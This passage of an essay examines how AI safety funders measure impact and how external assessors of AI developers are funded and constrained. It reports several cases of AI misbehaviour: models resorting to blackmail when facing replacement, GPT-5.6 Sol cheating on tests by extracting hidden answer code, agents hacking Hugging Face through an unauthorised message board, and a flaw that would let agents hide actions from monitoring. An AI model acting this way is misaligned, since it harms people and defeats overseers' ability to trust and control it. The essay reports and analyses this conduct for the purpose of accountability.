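Counterfactual counting measures what would have changed if one grant had not existed. Without the developer's grant, the monitor would have arrived three months later, so at 10 thefts a month the grant prevented 30 thefts. Removing either the charity's grant or the government's would have changed nothing, so each gets zero.

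A more careful way to share the credit is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. It imagines the three grants arriving one at a time, works out how much each adds when it arrives, and averages over all six possible orders. The developer's grant comes first in two orders and adds 240. In the other four, another group is already at work, so it adds only 30:

(2 × 240 + 4 × 30) ÷ 6 = 100

The charity and the government get 70 each by the same method.

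| Method | Developer | Charity | Government | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 240 | 240 | 240 | 720 |
| Shared equally | 80 | 80 | 80 | 240 |
| Shared by Shapley value | 100 | 70 | 70 | 240 |
| Counterfactual | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The counterfactual row looks harsh on the charity. The row's total is far below 240 because the three grants could replace one another. Nobody knew beforehand which group would succeed. If each had an independent 50% chance, there was a 12.5% chance that the charity's group would succeed and the other two would fail. The charity's grant would then have been decisive, and the monitor would have prevented 210 thefts, so the expected effect of the grant when the charity made it was to prevent about 26 thefts. A funder that judged the charity only by the final result would discourage it from funding research as a backup to other people's.

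The developer's figure also depends on what it would have installed otherwise. If an older filter would have stopped 6 of the 10 monthly thefts, the new monitor prevents only 4 more a month, and its three-month head start prevents 12 thefts instead of 30. If there was no older filter, but a 20% chance that the other groups would never have finished, the developer's grant prevented an expected 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 240 = 72 thefts.

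So the developer could report any number from 12 to 240 without saying anything false about the monitor. In an annual report, a researcher would probably name the monitor and the company that installed it, but would not mention the older filter, because only the developer knows what its engineers would otherwise have done.

### What AI safety funders have published

OpenAI's Superalignment grants should be a good test, since the programme is old enough to have results. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million in partnership with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, with grants of $100,000 to $2 million for academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers. The acceptance rate was below 2%, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024).

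OpenAI should know a fair amount about what its grantees did from their quarterly emails. But there appears to be no public list of the grantees and no report on what the $10 million achieved. This may be partly because the Superalignment team closed in May 2024. Anyone who wanted to assess the programme would have to find the grantees through announcements like Oxford's and the acknowledgements in their papers.

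At least half of the money for OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants came from Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, according to a comment on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*. If OpenAI and Schmidt Futures each reported every resulting paper as its own, adding up their reports would count each paper twice.

Anthropic publishes more about its fellows. It says that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and that over 65% have published work from their fellowship. Its original aim was for every fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author. The 65% may rise, since some fellows have probably not had time to publish.

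Anthropic also makes one claim about impact. A fellow developed a way to quickly block a whole class of new jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of examples. Anthropic calls this work "a key component" of its ASL3 safeguards, the stricter protections it uses for models that might help someone build weapons. This claim is much better evidence than a count of papers, because we can tell from it which research was used, who used it and for what. We can't tell how many attacks the method stopped or what Anthropic would have used without it. Anthropic was also the funder, the user and the only source for the claim, though it knows best what is in its own safeguards.

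The programme's other results are harder to connect to safer systems. In one project, fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated companies and found that models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. The finding is alarming and useful, but to count it as impact, someone would have to show which developer changed a model because of it.

The share of fellows who later joined Anthropic is an even less direct measure of the research's effect. A fellow who joins may make Claude safer, but they might have joined without the fellowship, or an equally good researcher might have filled the job instead.

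The AI Safety Fund has described finished benchmarks without naming a safeguard that changed because of them, and UK AISI won't have final reports from the longest Alignment Project grants until 2028. Outsiders can learn something without waiting for the funder to report. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked up what had become of a philanthropic fund's early grantees, using only public information because contacting people would have taken much more effort. This method finds papers and new organisations but misses a grantee who privately talked a developer out of a bad decision.

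### Programmes without a comparison group

The broadest check so far is *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026). It examined what 17 programmes that train or place AI safety researchers, including Anthropic's fellowship, had published about their results. At least $70 million has gone into such programmes.

| What the programme has published | Programmes out of 17 |
| --- | --- |
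| Results for a comparison group | 0 |
| Measures of success chosen before a group of fellows started | 0 |
| Full cost per result | 1 |
| Response rate for its survey | 2 |
| Caveats alongside its main figure | 2 |

The programmes that discuss what would have happened without them all rely on asking participants. MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, is one of the more open programmes. In its survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the programme. Only 46% of alumni replied, so the figure for all alumni could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, though it would be about 78% if those who replied are typical. Respondents could also answer "possibly" with little reason to think the programme made the difference, and they may not know what they would have done without it.

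About 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway, so the programme may be measuring how well it selects people. Clay had the same problem in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which used over 600 profiles from nine fellowships. Preliminary figures showed that around 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety, and Clay asked for help finding out how many would have been there without the fellowships.

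Only one of the 17 programmes, AI Safety Camp, commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Holton and Yagudin disclosed in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* that their firm's directors had attended the camp and had friends in its community, and said that Holton investigated independently. They warned that people who seemed to enter the field because of the camp were already interested and might not have needed it. Ryan Kidd of MATS suggested that AI Safety Camp paid for the study because its fundraising had largely failed, whereas better-funded programmes had little incentive to commission one. If so, funders could get more evaluations by asking for them.

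Some funders evaluate their grantees privately. Kidd says that Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety, has investigated MATS in detail several times but never shared the investigations publicly. They may be very good, but other funders and applicants can't learn from them.

None of the 17 programmes has an evaluation with a comparison group. The nearest example Thomas-Walters found is a 2024 study in which Fodor and Tidmarsh compared changes over time in people who attended effective altruism conferences with changes in people who didn't. Because it covered conferences, the study provides little evidence about whether a fellowship produces safety researchers.

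Fellowship programmes could estimate their effect fairly cheaply by comparing applicants who just got a place with those who just missed one. Most programmes turn away far more people than they accept, and they score their applicants, so they can identify these two groups, which are probably much alike. An evaluator could check 18 months later how many people in each group worked full-time on AI safety or had published. This information is largely public, so no survey would be needed, although the programme would need a lawful basis for using old applications this way.

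Small numbers are the main obstacle. Suppose 60% of 30 people just above the cutoff end up in AI safety, compared with 40% of 30 people just below it. The 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 25 points, so it could be due to chance. If ten programmes pooled their results, giving 300 people in each group, the margin would fall to about 8 points. Even then, the result would apply only to borderline applicants, and the effect on a programme's strongest fellows might be much larger or smaller.

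Kidd objected to a different proposal, which was to choose fellows at random from among the best applicants. Mentors volunteer their time and want the strongest people. The programme's most important results also typically take 6 to 18 months to appear after it ends, which is a long time to wait if very capable AI is only a few years away. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up what happened to applicants the programme has already accepted or rejected.

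An evaluator would still have to ask employers whom they would have hired instead. If an AI company had two equally good candidates and hired one because of the fellowship, the fellowship did not add anyone to the field.

It is even harder to show that jobs and papers lead to safer systems, partly because people disagree about which research helps. One reader of the audit gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers. Almost every developer uses some form of it, so it would score very high on any measure of adoption, but safety researchers still disagree about whether it made AI safer or helped companies build dangerous systems sooner.

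## Do contracts and intermediaries protect unwelcome findings?

A company's engineers know what they would have installed without a given piece of research, and the company can keep this private if it is embarrassing. An outside researcher who learns it may be able to publish it, depending on the agreement they signed.

Companies and researchers have tried two kinds of protection. A contract can give researchers a right to publish, and an intermediary, such as an institute or a fund, can stand between them and the company. Five tests help to compare these arrangements:

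- Who chooses the question?
- Who chooses the researchers?
- Who controls the data?
- Who can delay or block publication?
- Who can stop the money?

A company that controls only publication or only access to data may still be able to keep a finding from the public. For example, a right to publish doesn't help researchers if the company never gives them the data.

### Meta's research on the 2020 US election

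In 2020 Facebook (now Meta) agreed with outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram were affecting that year's presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics and chose the others. Meta covered the project's costs but didn't pay the academics. The team registered its hypotheses and analysis plans before seeing the results. The academics made the final decisions about what the papers said. Meta could check drafts for breaches of privacy or law, but it couldn't block a paper for reporting findings it disliked.

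These terms on publication were strong, but the terms on data were much weaker, because only Meta's staff could work with users' raw data. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's independent observer, assessed it in *Science* in July 2023, when the first papers appeared. He thought the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but he advised against using the project as a model, because the academics had only "independence by permission". They relied on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed, so they could not request datasets they didn't know about.

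A later dispute showed why this matters. In one experiment, the team replaced some users' normal feed, ranked by Meta's algorithm, with one that showed the newest posts first. Over three months the change had no measurable effect on political polarisation, and on Facebook it showed users more content from untrustworthy sources. This made the algorithm look fairly harmless. But Meta had also introduced 63 temporary measures around the election to limit misinformation and other dangerous posts. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues pointed out in a letter to *Science* that these measures overlapped with the experiment. They estimated that the number of times users viewed misinformation fell by at least 24%. If so, the experiment compared the newest-first feed with a version of the algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual.

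The researchers replied that they had warned readers the results might differ at another time or with another algorithm. Meta said it hadn't hidden the measures, since it had spoken publicly about emergency steps around the election. Both replies are reasonable, and the experiment is still good evidence about those three months. But many readers wanted to know what the algorithm does in an ordinary month, and Meta held the records of what each measure had changed and when.

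Bak-Coleman and colleagues object to the project's statistics as well. In another experiment, some participants stayed off Facebook for several weeks before the election, and this appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The p-value was 0.015, meaning that if staying off Facebook had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 1.5% of the time. That is below the usual limit of 0.05. However, the team was testing several outcomes, and every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten independent tests and no real effects, the probability of at least one false alarm is:

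1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The researchers therefore corrected for the number of tests. This raised the figure to 0.076, so they didn't count the result as significant. In an earlier paper on benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers had used a limit of 0.1, and in papers on voter turnout they had used the conventional 0.05. With a limit of 0.1, even the corrected result would have counted as an effect on the election.

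The election team's defence is that it chose its threshold before it saw the results, so it couldn't have picked one to make this result statistically insignificant. It also published both figures and told readers that leaving Facebook may have reduced votes for Trump. The correction was good practice. The well-being paper's loose standard deserves more criticism, as do readers who take 0.076 to mean that Facebook had no effect.

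Bak-Coleman and colleagues raise a more basic problem with experiments of this kind: polarisation may build up over years, so a break of a few weeks might not reverse it. People who leave Facebook also still live among people who use it, and may be affected by it through them. A right to publish can't fix this, because the experiment could only show what happens when individual users leave for a few weeks.

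### Two institutes that industry paid for

The Health Effects Institute is the best evidence that companies can pay for research that goes against their interests. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and makers of vehicles and engines founded it in 1980 to study the health effects of vehicle emissions. The EPA and industry have traditionally each paid half of its core budget. A committee of independent scientists, not the funders, selects the studies and oversees the work. A second committee reviews the results, and the institute publishes each study with the review, whatever the findings.

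In 1997 the EPA set stricter limits on fine particles in the air, relying heavily on two large American studies that had linked the particles to premature death. Industry groups questioned the studies and wanted the underlying data, which included confidential information about the participants. The Health Effects Institute, which was partly funded by vehicle makers, arranged for a new team led by Daniel Krewski to get the data and repeat the analysis. In 2000 the team reported that the original findings held up, which strengthened the case for regulation.

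The institute has also published findings in the opposite direction. In 2002 researchers on another of its studies discovered that the default settings of some common statistical software had inflated their estimates of the short-term risk from particles, and the institute published the lower figures.

Three American tobacco companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988. A board of outside scientists reviewed proposals, but tobacco executives on the Center's board of directors could also approve "special-reviewed" projects themselves. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared the two kinds of project in *Industry-Funded Research and Conflict of Interest* (1996). The projects that went through scientific review mostly concerned indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Barnes and Bero suggested that the companies may have used these projects to gain credibility and divert attention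 from second-hand smoke, and used the special-reviewed projects to get data for lawsuits and legislative debates. The Center closed under the 1998 legal settlement between the tobacco companies and the American states.

| Test | Meta's election research | Health Effects Institute | Center for Indoor Air Research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Academics, within what Meta's data allowed | Independent scientists | Outside scientists for some projects, tobacco executives for others |
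| Researchers | The two lead academics, working with Meta's staff | Independent scientists | Outside scientists for some projects, tobacco executives for others |
| Data | Meta | Mostly the funded researchers | Mostly the funded researchers |
| Publication | Academics, after Meta's privacy and legal checks | The institute, whatever the result | Mostly the funded researchers |
| Money | Meta | Vehicle makers and the government | Tobacco companies |

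The two institutes differed most in whether their funders could bypass the scientists. Vehicle makers couldn't get a study they wanted without going through the scientists, and they shared the cost with a regulator that had different interests. The tobacco companies could bypass the scientists and controlled all the money. Freedom to publish wouldn't have solved this, because tobacco executives could still choose projects likely to help them, as in industrial selection.

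The Health Effects Institute also had an easier job than a similar institute for AI would. Anyone can buy a car and measure its exhaust, and car makers don't hold the death records. An AI institute with the same governance would still have to ask developers for their unreleased models and internal records.

### What METR was allowed to publish

AI developers mostly make separate agreements with external assessors. One of the best-known assessors is METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. METR relies mainly on donations and accepts no funding from AI companies, but they give it substantial free use of their models.

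It largely meets the fifth test because it refuses company money. But an unpaid assessor may still need permission to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with assessors. These require an assessor to submit a publication to OpenAI and get written approval before releasing it. Confidential information includes anything an unreleased model produces and the terms of the contract itself. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its assessors and says payment never depends on the results.

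Confidentiality is a fairly narrow ground for objecting to a report, but accuracy is much wider because a company that disagrees with a conclusion can call it inaccurate.

METR's experience under these terms has been mostly good. In its review of how OpenAI had tested the risks of its gpt-oss models, METR (2025) made one material edit at OpenAI's request and left its conclusions unchanged. The edit removed a comparison between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers such drafts confidential. METR had used the comparison to discuss how OpenAI followed up on METR's recommendation to set clear criteria for danger thresholds. The edit was small, but it removed some of the rare public evidence about whether a company changed anything because of outside research.

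The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was a harder test, because some of the findings were unflattering. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The cheating made it very difficult to measure the length of software task that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

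OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's evaluation report. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR didn't change its conclusions or tone after their review. But METR warned that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

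OpenAI's approval is therefore only modestly reassuring. METR was free to publish anything based on information that had since become public, so OpenAI couldn't have suppressed everything unfavourable. We don't know whether OpenAI would have approved an alarming conclusion that relied entirely on its internal records.

METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies shared their most capable internal models and had no right to approve the final report. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down.

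A company could still leave the pilot silently at any point before approving the release of its information. It could also redact that information. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

A company that quietly withdraws from an assessment can mislead readers in the same way as one that never releases a safety study. If four of 20 assessments go badly and the companies withdraw from two of those four, the share of bad results looks like 11% (two of 18) instead of 20%. Announcing all 20 at the start would show that two were missing, just as a public register would reveal unreleased studies.

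METR also acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced both the exit option and how hard it pushed back on redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful researcher might do the same anyway, but a company that can refuse future access has some of the influence of a funder, even if it pays nothing.

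### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked into the software company Hugging Face, coordinating through an unauthorised message board. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine its records. METR took no payment. The outside investigation mostly covered one week in July. It didn't cover earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or how OpenAI investigated the hack and planned to prevent another.

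The researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents because they had so much material to review, even though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers. Researchers with full rights to publish can still miss findings if they lack time.

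METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, from 21 July to 11 August. They found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI told them that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

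This arrangement got an unwelcome finding to the people who could act on it. If OpenAI fixed the flaws because of the report, the work had impact in the strict sense. It was much less useful for accountability, since outsiders couldn't judge how serious the remaining problems were. There is an obvious reason to keep a flaw secret while it is unfixed, but that reason is weaker once the company has fixed it.

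### Employee-like access and the White House Accord

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that leading AI developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that he committed Anthropic to this without waiting for other companies, and that Altman called the proposal a great idea and said OpenAI would follow. If the developers kept these pledges in full, evaluators could look for problems that nobody had thought to show them, which the academics at Meta couldn't do.

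Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution replied that until the companies made firm, public commitments, such auditing would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled".

On 29 September President Trump and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. In it, the companies agree to four layers of control:

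1. They monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The fourth layer could help an assessor whose findings a safety team or product manager would prefer to ignore. But the signatories didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own assessor and negotiate access and publication separately.

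The Accord is 308 words long. In the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute notes that voluntary commitments under President Biden included specific guidelines on tests and transparency reports, which the Accord lacks. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warns that companies can put undue pressure on evaluators they hire. The White House didn't directly answer questions about how it would monitor compliance.

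### Three dismissals at OpenAI

About three weeks after Altman's pledge, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni similarly said that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

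OpenAI disputes this. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it says the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation found a significant breach of trust beyond what they described in their public letter. It says the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations.

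OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, and it generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The dispute matters for external assessment even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. Assessors who don't know which records to request depend on employees to explain what exists, and cautious employees will say less if they aren't sure what they may say. The former employees warned that their colleagues were already more reluctant to speak.

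OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the rules on what staff may tell assessors. It could also let assessors approach employees directly and report any attempt to restrict those conversations.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord. Depending on the assessment, OpenAI will provide model checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

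| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo can interview |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly its monitoring | One training run at first; the scope of the monitoring assessment isn't settled |
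| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, and how to fix unwanted behaviour | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Apollo has the most detailed public terms. According to the newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will publish two reports that include their methods, limitations and any questions they couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't object to a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This clearly improves on the monitoring review, whose assessors couldn't independently reveal redactions.

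The rules on conversations with staff are more restrictive. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers overruled a warning about a model. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it independently, for example from an email. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Requiring confirmation protects readers from rumours, but it also lets OpenAI reduce a specific, damaging finding to a note that information is missing.

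OpenAI's control over access is a bigger problem. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies, but these concerns about access rest largely on terms that OpenAI and the assessors announced themselves.

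METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. A thorough study of one run may well find an important problem, but it can't show how common that problem is in the company's other work.

As thezvi points out, the four assessments also leave out whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which matters for both impact and accountability. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with information on how test results influence decisions to release models. It could show whether safety research changes what the company does.

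Assessors differ in their financial ties to AI companies. METR takes no money from them. Apollo holds a grant from the AI Safety Fund, to which OpenAI has contributed. According to reports, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and Goodfire declined to pursue a deal, which is some evidence of independence. But much of Goodfire's role at OpenAI resembles contract work, and a company that helps debug a developer's models is poorly placed to audit that developer.

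All three dismissed researchers regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni said that before he left OpenAI, he had watched outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access that the company had already promised publicly. The criticism of the access is justified, since most people wouldn't call short assessments with selected staff employee-like access. But OpenAI describes this as a first phase, and the public announcement has an advantage over earlier pilots because the public will be able to tell if one of Apollo's two reports never appears.

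California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same week as the announcement, alleging that the Hugging Face hack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Courts can generally order a company in a lawsuit to hand over relevant records, which no assessor with a voluntary contract can do. But a lawsuit usually starts after something has gone wrong and may take years.

### A common fund for assessors

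When a company pays its own assessor, the assessor has a reason to keep the client happy. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. They propose a pooled fund that would select and pay the assessors, so that no developer would hire its own.

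Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 the top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so the contributions would have been:

0.0005 × $19 billion ≈ $10 million

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

One large developer could therefore contribute more in a year than the AI Safety Fund's $12 million total. An independent non-profit would run the new fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors and move them to a different company after a fixed period, so that they didn't become dependent on any one company.

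Koivula and Tlaie cite the AI Safety Fund's original administrator as a precedent. After it closed, the companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, took over, which is a reason to write the new fund's independence into its constitution. They also suggest that the Forum start the new fund. That would be practical, because the Forum already brings the companies together, but its board consists of company officers. If those officers wrote the fund's first rules, they could define a qualified assessor in a way that excluded their toughest critics.

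A pooled fund would also leave the companies in control of access. METR already works without their money, and OpenAI could still have blocked some of its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that funding alone isn't enough, and they want guaranteed access, a protected channel through which assessors can report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. Those penalties would be hard to enforce through a voluntary fund, because a company could stop contributing.

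The fund could set some useful conditions by itself. It could announce each assessment before it begins, publish the terms, and say publicly when a company withdraws or refuses access. It could also pay assessors in full when a company ends an assessment early, so they wouldn't lose income by insisting on an unwelcome finding.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-financed standards body. Such a body could settle questions that a fund can't settle by paying assessors, such as how much access they need and what a company may redact. Common terms would also stop a company from choosing the assessor that accepts the weakest terms.

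The obvious objection is that developers would be paying for the body that sets their own standards. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a related criticism of Amodei's call for leading laboratories to agree on common standards, arguing that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests shouldn't write the rules for such an important technology. Cohere competes with those laboratories and might suffer from rules that suit them, so Gomez has a stake in the matter but also a good reason to notice the danger.

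A standards body could reduce this risk by publishing its drafts, giving outside scientists the deciding votes and charging companies a compulsory fee. The government could mandate the fee and contribute money too, as the EPA did for the Health Effects Institute. But the EPA had a duty to regulate air pollution, whereas the Trump administration wants American AI companies to move fast and has praised their "self-policing". A government with those priorities might be as reluctant as the companies to publish an alarming result, so the body would need protection from both funders.
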